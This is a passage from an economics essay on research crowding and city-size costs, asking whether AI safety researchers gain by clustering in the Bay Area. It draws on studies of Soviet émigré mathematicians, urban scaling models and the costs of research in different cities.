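One more AI safety researcher in Berkeley could lower other people's output through crowding, even if housing there were free and the roads were empty. Two teams might unknowingly run the same experiment, or the newcomer might take a job that someone equally good would otherwise have had. Unlike congestion, crowding depends on how many people do similar research, not how many live in the same city.

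Some crowding among researchers doesn't depend on where they live. A mathematician in Denver and another in Berkeley submit papers to the same journals, and may be racing to prove the same theorem. Other crowding is local, such as competition among people in Berkeley for desks in a workspace there or for a supervisor who meets students in person.

Suppose a newcomer would write two papers a year, but competition across the field would reduce other researchers' output by 0.5 papers. In Berkeley, but not in Denver, competition for local supervisors would reduce it by another 0.2. The newcomer would then add a net 1.3 papers a year in Berkeley and 1.5 in Denver. The field-wide loss affects whether a foundation should fund another researcher at all, but it is the same in both cities, so only the local loss matters for choosing between them.

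Moretti's cluster-size elasticity reflects local crowding, which may be why Wiebe found a negative elasticity for less productive inventors. Moretti's estimate leaves out most field-wide crowding because his baselines remove anything that affects a whole field equally in a given year. A field can therefore be badly crowded overall even if its members produce more in larger clusters.

### Duplicated ideas

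Many growth models of the early 1990s predicted that economies with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized countries contradicted this, and proposed a model in which new ideas depend on researchers as follows:

new ideas per year = δ L^λ A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The power λ allows for duplication. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas they produce if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because some of them discover the same things. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

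Such a number could arise in a field with 20 promising ideas, where each researcher picks one at random without knowing the others' choices. Ten researchers would cover about 8.0 different ideas on average, and 20 would cover about 12.8. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the ideas covered by 1.6, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.68. A 21st researcher would have only a 36% chance of picking an idea nobody else is working on.

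λ plays the same role as the power 1 + α in the earlier formula for a cluster's total output, S^(1+α). A λ of 0.68 is like an elasticity α of −0.32, except that λ applies to everyone working on the same ideas, wherever they live.

Duplication is different from running out of easy ideas, which the power φ describes. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares research to fishing in a pond with 100 fish. Each catch may make the next one harder, in which case φ is negative, but φ is positive if past discoveries help today's researchers. In this analogy, λ describes how much people fishing at the same time get in each other's way.

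*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) showed that output per researcher has fallen sharply in many industries. Doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. We can't estimate λ from this figure alone, because the number of researchers and the stock of past discoveries grew together. If λ were 0.75, for example, 18 times as many researchers would have the effect of about nine times as many (18^0.75 = 8.7). Duplication would then account for a factor of about two in the increase, and harder ideas for the remaining factor of about nine.

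A shortage of easy ideas affects researchers equally in every city. Researchers in different cities can also duplicate each other's work, but location might affect how often they do. If the 20 researchers in the example told each other their plans, they could cover all 20 ideas. People who share a workspace are more likely to find out that they have chosen the same project, but they are also more likely to adopt each other's interests. None of these studies measured which effect is larger in a hub. Some duplication is useful, since a second team may catch the first one's mistake.

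### When Soviet mathematicians arrived

The collapse of the Soviet Union was close to an experiment in crowding. For decades the Soviet government had restricted contact with foreign scientists, and Soviet mathematicians had specialised in different fields from American ones. Between 1984 and 1989, they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After 1992, about 1,050 of them emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

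Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared American mathematicians who had worked in Soviet specialities with those who had not, before and after 1992. Hardly anyone had expected the Soviet collapse, so the Americans had not chosen their fields with the new competition in mind.

The newcomers were few compared with the 29,392 active American mathematicians, but between 1978 and 1991 they had published an average of 17.8 papers each, against 6.7 for the Americans. Their share of the papers in the ten most Soviet fields rose from almost nothing to about 12%.

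After the influx, an American whose mix of fields exactly matched the Soviet one published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose mix was unrelated to it. Over 17 years that is 2.2 papers, or about a third of the 6.8 that the average American published. Few Americans' work overlapped so closely, so Borjas and Doran's description of this as the loss to the average American is misleading. Among American doctoral supervisors, the average overlap was 0.09 on a scale where 1 is an exact match, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers, or 3%. By another measure of overlap, the most exposed quarter of Americans published about 14% fewer papers than expected.

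An exact match roughly tripled the chance that a mathematician with less than ten years' experience would stop publishing in any given year. The same measure of overlap showed no clear effect on more experienced mathematicians.

Americans learned from the newcomers' work, and the share of their citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled. But the number of jobs barely changed. American doctoral departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, while the number at the highest-ranked departments fell slightly. So an experienced émigré who took a post usually kept someone else out of it.

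### Did total output fall?

To find out whether the arrivals increased total American output, Borjas and Doran estimated how many papers the existing mathematicians would have published without them. Their estimate for 1992–1999 projected each person's earlier career forwards, and their estimate for 1992–2008 used the comparison between more and less exposed mathematicians.

| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
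|---|---|---|
| Expected from existing American mathematicians | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Published by existing American mathematicians | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by Soviet émigrés in the United States | 371 | 433 |
| Actual total minus expected total | −236 | +284 |

Neither difference in the last row is statistically distinguishable from zero. Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés' papers replaced papers that Americans would otherwise have written, and did not greatly increase the total.

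The results for the longer period are also consistent with the émigrés having displaced nobody, in which case they would have raised the total by their own 433 papers. The 95% confidence interval for the change, about −40 to +610, includes that figure. The interval for the shorter period, about −610 to +140, excludes the corresponding gain of 371. But that estimate assumes the émigrés caused the whole gap between projected and actual careers, although federal funding for mathematics also fell slightly in the 1990s.

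Counting papers may also be the wrong test. If journals can publish only so many papers, more good mathematicians will mean more rejections, even if they prove more theorems in total. Borjas and Doran acknowledge that they can't tell whether mathematicians who stopped publishing had stopped writing papers or could no longer get them accepted.

Citations give some information about quality. The existing American mathematicians' papers received about 1,500 fewer citations a year than expected, while the émigrés' papers received about 2,900 citations a year. The net gain of roughly 4% is again too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Borjas and Doran see a plausible but weak case that slightly more interesting theorems replaced less interesting ones. They add that some of the lost theorems might have led to important results later.

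There is therefore good evidence that newcomers displaced Americans working on similar problems, but much weaker evidence that mathematics as a whole gained nothing. On either estimate, the 336 émigrés probably raised the American total by fewer papers than they published themselves.

### Competing with neighbours or with the whole field

Soviet mathematicians had to emigrate to compete for American jobs, but they could compete for journal space from Moscow. Borjas and Doran used this difference to separate the two kinds of competition, repeating their analysis in 26 countries. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, productivity fell more where more émigrés had arrived, after adjusting for the émigrés' quality. It also tended to fall more where mathematicians published in journals they shared with the rest of the world. Together, these two factors accounted for about 80% of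 the variation in losses among the ten countries.

With only ten countries, such a close fit is easy to get by chance. When all 26 countries were included, the two factors explained 17% to 37% of the variation, and the effect of émigré numbers became much smaller. Israel took in émigrés equal to 12% of its mathematicians, eight times the American proportion, yet its estimated loss was smaller than the American loss and not clearly different from zero.

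"Local" competition here also means competition within a country. A mathematician in Denver can apply for a job in Berkeley, so a shortage of American posts affects both cities. There is some evidence of crowding within individual departments. Younger mathematicians were about 10 percentage points more likely to move elsewhere if their institution hired an émigré, while older ones were no more likely to move. Some departments may have hired an émigré to replace a younger colleague who had left or failed to get tenure, but Borjas and Doran think this is unlikely to be the main explanation because the émigrés were generally more senior.

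*Which Peers Matter?* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) offers a more direct comparison. It examined how the output of mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union changed when they lost people working on the same topics, colleagues in the same department, or co-authors to emigration. Mathematicians with promising careers may have had more colleagues who could get jobs abroad, which would distort a simple comparison. To reduce this problem, the study used the share of each group with Jewish surnames as an instrument for these losses. Jewish mathematicians were more than twice as likely to emigrate, partly because of Soviet antisemitism and partly because Israel offered them citizenship.

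Researchers published about 7% more papers a year when 10% of the people working on their topics left. When 10% of their departmental colleagues left, they published about 5% more, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a decrease. The difference was clearer in leading journals, where output still rose after competitors on the same topics left but barely changed after departmental colleagues left. This suggests that most of the crowding came from across the field rather than from within departments. However, the end of the Soviet system was disrupting every department's funding in the 1990s, so the results are an uncertain guide to a growing field.

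Losing co-authors had no clear effect on average. But for the 5% of mathematicians with the best co-authors, losing a tenth of those co-authors reduced output by about 8%. These mathematicians published fewer papers even when the study excluded papers written with future émigrés. The benefits of having an excellent collaborator seem to outweigh the competition, but the benefits of merely working on the same topic as someone do not.

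In *Why Stars Matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl found that hiring a star did not raise the overall productivity of a university department's existing staff. Colleagues who worked on related subjects produced more, but those in unrelated areas produced less. These losses look like local crowding, perhaps over money or students, since the colleagues who produced less were not competing with the star for the same discoveries.

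A star may therefore help researchers in the same field and department while making competition harder for distant rivals. If so, a researcher who moved away from a hub would lose much of the help and still face the competition. Agrawal and colleagues also found that hiring a star helped mainly by improving later recruitment, particularly at middle-ranking institutions. One strong senior hire might therefore matter more to a new AI safety group in Denver than several junior ones, although the field gains less if the later recruits would have done equally good work elsewhere.

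### Attention in large fields

Researchers also compete for readers. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. They argue that when too many papers appear at once, readers turn to papers that are already famous, and new ideas crowd each other out before any can gain a following.

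In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year. When it published 100,000, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the share going to the least-cited half fell from 44% to about 20%. Across all subjects, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields publishing 100,000.

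New papers in large fields were also less likely to be "disruptive", meaning that later papers cite them but not the older work they built on. In fields with 1,000 papers a year, 49% of new papers were disruptive, compared with 27% in fields with 10,000 and 13% in fields with 100,000.

Part of this decline may come from the measure itself. A long reference list makes a paper look less disruptive because it gives later authors more chances to cite one of the same sources. Large fields are also often older, and their central ideas may have settled for good reasons. Chu and Evans found that field size still mattered after allowing for the passage of time, but they say they can't rule out other causes. They also note that molecular biology, which few people would call stagnant, has had the same paper at the top of its citation ranking every year since 1982.

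AI safety is still near the small end of this range. Even by the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad definition, the field produced only about 5,000 articles a year between 2017 and 2022. But safety papers compete for attention with the far larger literature on machine learning, so the problem may be worse than the field's size suggests.

This competition for attention is almost entirely across the whole field, since most papers are online. A researcher in Berkeley may get more attention by describing a result to influential people in person. That gives individuals a good reason to move there, but some of the attention will come at the expense of other people's papers, so the field gains less than the individual does.

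### When a grant creates the post

American mathematics had a nearly fixed number of jobs when the Soviet émigrés arrived, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a foundation pays for new ones. At the time, Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American mathematics, and all of them refused. If the foundations had agreed, the newcomers might have displaced fewer people. A grant for an AI safety researcher adds a post if the money would not otherwise have paid for someone else in the field.

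However, the grant does not add an experienced supervisor, and a shortage of mentors could make an additional junior researcher less useful. This crowding is local if supervision has to happen in person. If mentors can work just as well by video call, the crowding is field-wide, and moving the researcher from Berkeley to Denver would not relieve the shortage.

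## How rent, commuting and congestion grow with city size

A nurse who moves to the Bay Area adds as much to its rents and traffic as an AI safety researcher does. AI safety researchers are probably a few hundred of the more than seven million people there, so one more has almost no effect on either. But that researcher, or whoever pays their salary, still bears the cost of living in a place that size. A larger city is worthwhile only if it adds more to productivity than to costs, and the two rise with population at different rates.

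### Henderson's model

Economists usually compare the two with a model that goes back to Henderson's *The Sizes and Types of Cities* (1974). Henderson published a simpler version in 2005, which Sarkar (2026), in *Superlinear cities, finite limits*, restates. Output per worker in a city of n workers is An^δ, where δ is its elasticity with respect to the number of workers. All the jobs are at the centre of a circular city, and every household has a plot of the same size. A city with four times as many workers therefore covers four times the area and is twice as wide, which makes the average commute twice as long. Commuting cost per worker thus rises with the square root of n, and a worker's income after commuting is

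I(n) = An^δ − Cn^(1/2)

A 1% increase in the number of workers raises output per worker by δ% and commuting cost by about 0.5%. Income after commuting peaks where these two changes are worth the same amount of money, which happens when commuting takes a share 2δ of output. The peak exists as long as δ is between 0 and 0.5. These figures assume that δ is 0.05 and put the peak at one million workers:

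| Workers | Wage | Commuting cost | Income after commuting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | $93,300 | $5,000 | $88,300 |
| 1 million | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| 4 million | $107,200 | $20,000 | $87,200 |
| 16 million | $114,900 | $40,000 | $74,900 |

Wages never stop rising in this example. Workers in the largest city are worse off only because their commuting costs have risen by more.

The equation leaves out rent. In the city of one million workers, the average commuting cost is $10,000, so the cost for someone at the edge is $15,000, because the average distance to the centre of a circle is two thirds of its radius. Someone who lives next to the office avoids this cost, so competition for central homes pushes their rent up by $15,000. Everyone's rent and commuting costs then add up to $15,000. On average, $5,000 of this is rent, which goes to landowners, and $10,000 is time and fuel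 used up in commuting. A foundation that covers a tenant's living costs should count both, but for the city as a whole the rent is mainly a transfer from tenants to landowners.

The best size also depends on a city's industries, so even within the model no single size is best for all cities. In industries where firms gain more from being near each other, δ is higher and the peak comes at a larger population.

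### Three limits to city size

Sarkar's version replaces the square root with a power that researchers can estimate from data. Total benefits and total costs in a city of N people are

B(N) = AN^β and D(N) = CN^γ

Here β is the scaling exponent for benefits and γ is the exponent for costs. Henderson's model is the case where β = 1 + δ and γ = 1.5.

Costs as a share of benefits are (C/A)N^(γ−β). If γ is larger than β, this share grows with population until costs overtake benefits. The city then has a best size even if benefits per person keep rising forever, as patents per person do in the American scaling studies. If γ is smaller than β, the share shrinks, and a large enough city always gains from growing further. If the two are equal, the share stays the same and there is no peak.

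When γ is above β and both are above 1, Sarkar derives three different limits. Net benefit per person is AN^(β−1) − CN^(γ−1). It stops rising where the slopes of the two terms are equal, so that A(β−1)N^(β−2) = C(γ−1)N^(γ−2). Solving for N gives the population that maximises net benefit per person:

N_A = [A(β−1) / C(γ−1)]^(1/(γ−β))

Total net benefit is AN^β − CN^γ. It stops rising where AβN^(β−1) = CγN^(γ−1), which gives a larger population:

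N_T = [Aβ / Cγ]^(1/(γ−β))

Net benefit falls to zero where AN^β = CN^γ, at a population larger still:

N_0 = (A/C)^(1/(γ−β))

Dividing one of these by another cancels A and C, so the ratios between the three populations depend only on the exponents. Sarkar's example uses β = 1.15 and γ = 1.90, which makes N_T 5.58 times N_A, and N_0 10.90 times N_A. To see what this means in money, let N_A be one million people, each with a benefit of $100,000 a year:

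| Population | Benefit per person | Cost per person | Net benefit per person | Total net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (N_A) | $100,000 | $16,700 | $83,300 | $83 billion |
| 5.58 million (N_T) | $129,400 | $78,300 | $51,100 | $285 billion |
| 10.90 million (N_0) | $143,100 | $143,100 | $0 | $0 |

Between one million and 5.58 million people, each arrival makes the average resident worse off but still raises the city's total. Two politicians could therefore agree on every number in the table and disagree about whether the city should grow, because one wants the highest average and the other wants the largest total.

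### How fast costs rise

The exponent of 1.90 in the example is much higher than most published estimates. Sarkar collected several of these from other studies. Louf and Barthelemy estimated the one for hours lost to traffic delay in 2014, and Heinrich Mora and colleagues estimated those for American incomes and housing costs in 2021. The last two columns follow from the exponents:

| Benefit (exponent) | Cost (exponent) | Extra benefit per person when population doubles | Extra cost per person when population doubles |
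|---|---|---|---|
| US wages (1.12) | Traffic delay (1.27) | 9% | 21% |
| Income of the poorest tenth, US (1.01) | Their housing costs (1.11) | 0.7% | 8% |
| Income of the richest tenth, US (1.27) | Their housing costs (1.29) | 21% | 22% |
| Economic output, China (1.16) | Commutes of an hour or more (1.30) | 12% | 23% |

Costs rise faster than benefits in every row, but people in larger cities aren't necessarily worse off, because a cost can grow quickly and still be small. Suppose drivers lose 40 hours a year to delays in one city and 48 in another with twice the population. The extra eight hours are about 0.4% of a full-time working year, while wages are 9% higher.

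Housing is a much larger expense, and its effect depends on income. If the poorest tenth spend half their income on housing, an 8% rise in housing costs takes 4% of their income, but their income is only 0.7% higher in the larger city. If the richest tenth spend a fifth of theirs, a 22% rise takes about 4%, and their income is 21% higher. Sorting exaggerates the 21% gain, since the highest earners in New York are different people from those in Boise and might earn more anywhere.

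Other problems of large cities don't follow the same pattern. In the American estimates that Sarkar cites, robbery rises much faster than wages (1.38), but larceny, which is theft without force, rises slightly more slowly than population (0.98).

Sarkar also made new estimates for 102 Australian urban areas. In an urban area with twice the population, average rent is about 4.7% higher and average earnings are 2.1% higher. The average distance to work is 8.5% longer among people who travel less than 50 kilometres, but when journeys of up to 250 kilometres are included, distance no longer rises detectably faster than earnings.

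### Why Sarkar's populations are not ideal sizes

For each pair of exponents, Sarkar's paper lists the populations that would maximise net benefit. Those for total net benefit all lie between 15.5 and 18.3 million. The exponents give only the ratios between the three limits, so to get populations, Sarkar assumed that benefits and costs break even at 40 million people, roughly the size of the world's largest city, Jakarta. Assuming 80 million instead would have doubled every result, so these figures don't show how large cities should be.

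The close agreement between the pairs also comes from the algebra. As γ gets closer to β, the ratio N_T/N_0 approaches e^(−1/β), which is between 0.37 and 0.46 for any β from 1 to 1.3. Almost any realistic pair of exponents therefore gives an N_T of about two fifths of the assumed break-even population.

The population that maximises net benefit per person varies widely between pairs. The pair for the richest tenth of Americans gives 1.1 million people, while the pair for the poorest tenth gives less than one hundredth of a person. Sarkar warns against treating any of these figures as estimates of ideal city size. Each pair compares only one cost with one benefit, and a real calculation would need all the costs and benefits in the same units.

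### The cost of living in a larger French city

A more direct measure is how much extra money residents need to stay equally well off as their city grows. *The Costs of Agglomeration* (Combes, Duranton and Gobillon, 2019) estimates this for French cities using data on house prices, land sales and household spending.

Their method relies on the trade-off between rent and commuting in Henderson's model. People who live in the very centre hardly commute, so house prices there should reflect both the demand for housing and the commuting that residents avoid. The elasticity of living costs with respect to population is then the share of spending that goes on housing multiplied by the elasticity of central house prices.

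Combes and colleagues compared 277 urban areas of the same physical size and with similar residents. They found that prices in the centre rise with population, with an elasticity of 0.208 for houses and 0.597 for land. The two estimates are consistent, because land makes up about 36% of the cost of a new house and 36% of 0.597 is 0.215, which is close to 0.208.

Population could also depend on prices, since people may move to a city because it is cheap. To reduce this problem, the researchers used instrumental variables that included January temperatures, the number of hotel rooms and each city's population in the 19th century. Most of the resulting elasticities for house prices were between 0.20 and 0.27.

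The overall cost of a larger population depends mainly on how much new housing the city can build:

| Elasticity of living costs | 100,000 people | 1 million people | Paris (12 million people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City can't expand outwards | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
| City can expand outwards | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| Over 12 years, before housing catches up | 0.124 | 0.210 | 0.304 |

If the population of Paris rises by 10%, residents need about 0.8% more money to maintain their standard of living when the city can't expand, and 0.4% more when it can. Over the first 12 years they need almost 3% more, because builders take time to respond. Costs rise faster in large cities mainly because residents spend a larger share of their budgets on housing (39% in Paris, compared with 16% in a city of 100,000).

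French wages rise with city population with an elasticity of only about 0.02 to 0.03. When cities can expand as their populations grow, residents of a small city gain slightly more from higher wages than they lose to higher living costs, while residents of Paris lose slightly more than they gain. Combes and colleagues infer that people accept this loss because large cities are somewhat more pleasant to live in. Their measure treats every resident as a tenant or buyer, but people who already own a home in Paris gain when its price rises.

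The elasticity also shows how much a newcomer costs everyone else. If each Parisian spends €40,000 a year, one more resident raises the others' combined living costs by about 0.081 × €40,000, or €3,240 a year. Much of this is higher rent, which goes to landlords, so the loss to the city as a whole is smaller.

If rent, commuting and congestion eventually offset the benefits of size, large cities should stop growing faster than small ones. Musso and colleagues found a pattern like this between 1975 and 2025. In less urbanised countries, cities of more than a million people grew about 7% faster than the national average, while in more urbanised countries they grew no faster. Congestion and housing costs are one possible reason, but more urbanised countries also have fewer people left in the countryside to move to cities, and the researchers didn't separate the two effects.

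### Why cities may be too large or too small

In the city from Sarkar's example, a newcomer gets the same benefits and bears the same costs as everyone else. But newcomers also create spillovers and congestion costs for other people, which they normally ignore when deciding whether to move. The amounts follow from the exponents:

| Population | Newcomer's own net benefit | Spillover to others | Congestion cost to others | Change in the city's total |
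|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | $76,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | $84,000 |
| 1 million | $83,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $83,000 |
| 2.5 million | $77,000 | $17,000 | $34,000 | $60,000 |
| 4.6 million | $60,000 | $19,000 | $59,000 | $20,000 |

Net benefit per person is highest at one million people, where the spillover and the congestion cost are equal.

Suppose that people outside this city live in towns where each has a net benefit of $60,000 and no effect on anyone else. They will keep moving to the city until life there is no better than in the towns. This happens at 4.6 million people, when nobody is better off than if the city had never existed. The last person to arrive adds $20,000 to the city's total net benefit but would have added $60,000 in a town. The best size for the country is 2.5 million, where one more person adds the same amount in either place. A charge of $17,000 a year per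 resident, the difference between the congestion cost and the spillover at that size, would stop the city growing beyond it.

Another city might relieve the crowding, but nobody can build one alone. If this city had only 20,000 people, each would have a net benefit of about $55,000, less than in the towns. A newcomer would add $63,000 to the total, including the spillover, but isn't paid for the spillover and so has no reason to come. New cities can therefore fail to form while old ones become too crowded, which is the traditional argument, going back to Henderson, that cities tend to be too large. A developer who owned a whole site could solve the problem by attracting many people at once and recovering the cost through rents.

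Existing residents would prefer the city to stop at one million people, where their net benefit is highest. If they can block new homes, 1.5 million people who should live there will stay in the towns. In this example, the city's advantage over the towns is $23 billion a year if it stops at one million people and $42 billion a year if it grows to 2.5 million.

Albouy, Behrens and colleagues (2019) show in *The optimal distribution of population across cities* that this holds generally when some sites are better than others. If every site were equally good, it would make sense to stop each city at the size its residents prefer and start another. But if the next site is worse, the country gains by letting the city on the best site grow further, even though its residents will feel that it is too large. Their model also includes taxes, which can have a similar effect because someone who moves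 to a high-wage city pays more tax that benefits people elsewhere. They conclude that the largest cities, on the best sites, tend to be too small, and that smaller cities on worse sites tend to be too large.

The theory alone can't settle whether the Bay Area is too large or too small. It would probably be too large if people could move there freely without paying for the congestion they cause, but the evidence on housing suggests they can't move there freely.

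### Limits on building

*Urban Growth and Its Aggregate Implications* (Duranton and Puga, 2023) compares house prices at the edges of American metropolitan areas with the cost of land and construction. A new house there shouldn't cost much more than the two combined. A quarter-acre of farmland at the edge costs about $2,500 on average, and a basic house of 2,000 square feet costs about $143,000 to build. But in seven large metropolitan areas, including San Francisco, New York, Boston and Washington, the price of a house at the edge was more than $200,000 above the combined cost, even after allowing for the builder's profit.

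Duranton and Puga found no relationship between the size of this gap and how many homes a place was building. If the gap were temporary, caused by builders responding slowly to demand, places with larger gaps should have been building more. Planning rules were stricter in larger cities and in those hemmed in by water or steep slopes, where each additional resident causes more congestion. We would expect both patterns if residents use planning rules to keep their city near the size they prefer.

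They then estimated how benefits and costs rise with population. The elasticity of benefits was 0.08, half from an immediate increase in earnings and half from workers learning more on the job in larger cities. The elasticity of costs was 0.11, of which 0.07 came from the greater distance to the centre and 0.04 from slower traffic. They estimated the 0.07 in three ways, from household driving, from rents in different neighbourhoods and from house prices in different cities, and got almost the same results.

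These costs rise much more slowly than in Henderson's model, where the equivalent elasticity is 0.5. Many jobs and shops are outside the centre, so a household that lives twice as far from it drives only about 5% more.

Duranton and Puga measured the effect of planning rules by calculating what would have happened if the seven areas had allowed more building between 1980 and 2010, at the rate of a fairly permissive American city. The Bay Area would have had 9.9 million people in 2010 instead of 7.4 million. Its output per person would have been 2.35% higher, but longer journeys and higher housing costs would have slightly outweighed the gain, leaving existing residents 0.04% worse off. People living in rural areas and newcomers to cities would have been 6.55% better off. Across the country, output per person would have risen by almost 8%, and consumption per person, which excludes commuting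 and housing costs, by about 2%.

The estimate of 2% hardly changes with other plausible elasticities, but it depends on the model's structure. In the model, urban costs at the size residents prefer must equal 0.08/0.11, or 73%, of output per worker. American households spend only about half their budgets on housing and transport, so the model probably exaggerates these costs. It also assumes that newcomers would be as productive as the people already there. Salim Furth objects in Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* that the next people to move to the Bay Area would probably be less suited to its technology industry than those who chose it first. If so, the gain from more building would be smaller.

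Hsieh and Moretti estimated a national gain from relaxing planning rules, but Greaney's correction almost eliminated it. According to Market Urbanism, Hsieh disputes the correction on the grounds that it ignores economy-wide adjustments, which doesn't address the coding errors.

Even if Greaney is right, the tiny gain doesn't show that limits on building are harmless. In Hsieh and Moretti's model, each worker who moves lowers wages in the new city and raises them in the old one, so the effects nearly cancel out. The model leaves out the productivity gains that make larger cities worthwhile, and in it an existing resident would always prefer the city to have fewer people. The French estimates are better evidence on the narrower question of what makes large cities expensive. They suggest that about half of the long-run increase in living costs comes from preventing cities from spreading outwards.

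### How much the exact size matters

In all of these models, net benefit per person changes slowly near its peak. If benefits per person rise with population with elasticity p, and costs with elasticity q, a city whose population is x times the best size loses a share of its net benefit equal to roughly

½ × p × q × (ln x)²

When p and q are small, as most measured elasticities are, this loss is tiny. The exact losses are:

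| Model | p | q | Half the best size | Twice the best size | Four times the best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson, with δ = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarkar's example | 0.15 | 0.90 | 2.6% | 4.2% | 21.9% |
| Duranton and Puga | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

By Duranton and Puga's estimates, residents of a city ten times its best size would be less than 3% worse off than at the best size. Combes and colleagues also concluded that residents' welfare changes fairly little with size in French cities that can expand.

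A flat peak also makes the best city size very hard to estimate. In Duranton and Puga's model, making a city 1% more productive raises the population its residents prefer by 39%, because the elasticities for benefits and costs are so close. A small error in measuring productivity would therefore change the estimated best size of the Bay Area by millions of people.

The curve is flat only for people whose pay rises with the size of their city. Going by the French estimates, a researcher whose grant is the same everywhere would need about 4% more money to live as well in a city of two million people as in a city of one million, if the city can't expand.

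## Productivity gains set against the cost of doing research

A research grant has to cover colleagues' salaries, premises, equipment and, in AI, computing, and only some of these cost more in a large hub. *Place-Based Productivity and Costs in Science* (Gruber, Johnson and Moretti, 2022) provides the most direct comparison of these costs with the extra output of scientists in larger clusters, covering 133 American city regions.

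### What research costs in different cities

They began with national figures on how companies spend their research budgets. Wages take 38% and premises 5.1%. The other 56.9% goes on equipment, materials and other inputs, which they assumed cost the same everywhere. For each area they took wages from salaries reported to the jobs website Glassdoor, and estimated the price of laboratory space from commercial property sales and local house prices. The cost index for an area is then

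index = 100 × (0.38 × relative wages + 0.051 × relative property price + 0.569)

"Relative" means divided by the average across areas, so an average area has an index of 100. The San Francisco Bay Area had the highest index, at 127, followed by Honolulu (119) and Boston (116). Scientists in the Bay Area earned 57% more than average and property there cost nearly three times the average, but the index is only 27% above average because more than half of the budget goes to items that cost the same everywhere.

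The paper puts the gap between the most and least expensive areas at 38%, but that figure compares the Bay Area with Grand Rapids, Michigan, which is the tenth cheapest. The gap is 47% when the Bay Area is compared with the cheapest area, Joplin, Missouri, which has an index of 87.

Some of the salary data look doubtful. Raleigh-Durham, a well-known research centre in North Carolina, is listed as the third cheapest area, with scientists earning about $44,600, compared with $63,400 in Clarksburg-Morgantown, West Virginia. Glassdoor had no figures for some occupations in some areas, so Gruber and colleagues averaged those available, which may explain such oddities. The salaries also date from 2010 to 2020, before much of the recent boom in AI hiring.

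### How the balance changes with size

On average, an area with 10% more scientists had research costs about 0.1% higher. Moretti's elasticity of 0.0676 implies that each scientist there would produce about 0.67% more patents, a gain more than six times the difference in costs. Using census wages instead of Glassdoor's raises the cost difference to about 0.2%, still much smaller than the gain.

A single straight line hid a large difference between areas, however. Gruber and colleagues therefore also fitted a *spline*, a line made of several straight pieces that join at chosen points but can have different slopes. Theirs had three pieces. The joins were at 0.034% and 0.67% of all American inventors, which they chose by looking at where the trend in costs seemed to bend. The intervals in this table assume that the errors in the two estimates are independent:

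| Area's share of US inventors | Number of areas (approximate) | Rise in costs with 10% more scientists | Rise in output per scientist | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.034% | 17 | 0.37% | 0.64% | 0.26 points (−0.14 to 0.66) |
| 0.034% to 0.67% | 84 | −0.10% | 0.72% | 0.82 points (0.52 to 1.11) |
| Above 0.67% | 32 | 0.53% | 0.77% | 0.25 points (−0.13 to 0.63) |

In the largest areas, output still rises faster than costs, but the difference is not statistically significant. Gruber and colleagues conclude that the net gain from adding scientists there is close to zero. They also say the net gain is much larger in areas with few scientists, but their estimates support this only for the middle group. In the smallest areas, the net gain is about the same as in the largest, and equally uncertain.

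The top group is also broad, running from areas about the size of Kansas City's to the Bay Area, and the spline fits one line to all of them. Walsh's *Tech hubs are expensive, but (mostly) worth it, research finds* quotes Johnson as saying that the costs outweigh the gains at San Francisco's property prices, "at least for standard research and development". The spline can't be used to confirm this, because it doesn't estimate the Bay Area separately.

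The same paper also fits a curve that uses the square of the logarithm of size instead of a spline, so the slopes change gradually. On this curve, gains clearly exceed costs in the largest clusters. For a cluster with 10% of the country's inventors, the coefficients imply that 10% more scientists would raise output per scientist by about 1.8% and costs by only 0.44%. Gruber and colleagues describe the curvature in output as limited, but they calculated it for a place the size of Kansas City, where the gain is 0.74%. A curve of this shape can be badly wrong at the extremes, so it is no more trustworthy than the spline. The conclusion that gains and costs nearly balance in the largest hubs therefore depends on which curve is used.

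The comparison also relates output to the number of inventors in one field, but costs to the number of scientists in all fields. If the Bay Area's AI safety cluster doubled, the number of scientists in the region would barely change, so research costs would hardly rise. The cost estimates also compare areas at a single time, so they don't show how costs change when scientists arrive. Honolulu, for example, is expensive for reasons that have little to do with research.

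### What if the elasticity is wrong?

The gains in this comparison depend on Moretti's estimate, which Wiebe's corrected tests did not confirm as causal. If cluster size has no effect on output, the largest areas raise research costs without raising output. But Wiebe's corrected elasticity for the largest clusters in Moretti's data was higher than the original, at 0.143 or 0.219 depending on how the clusters are grouped by size.

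To see how much this matters, suppose that every scientist uses the same mix of equipment, premises and support staff wherever they work. The elasticity of research output per dollar is then the elasticity of output minus that of costs. For the largest areas, the cost elasticity is 0.0525:

| Assumed elasticity of output | Where it comes from | Change in output per dollar when the number of scientists doubles |
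|---|---|---|
| 0 | No causal effect | −3.6% |
| 0.0588 | Wiebe's overall estimate for top inventors | +0.4% |
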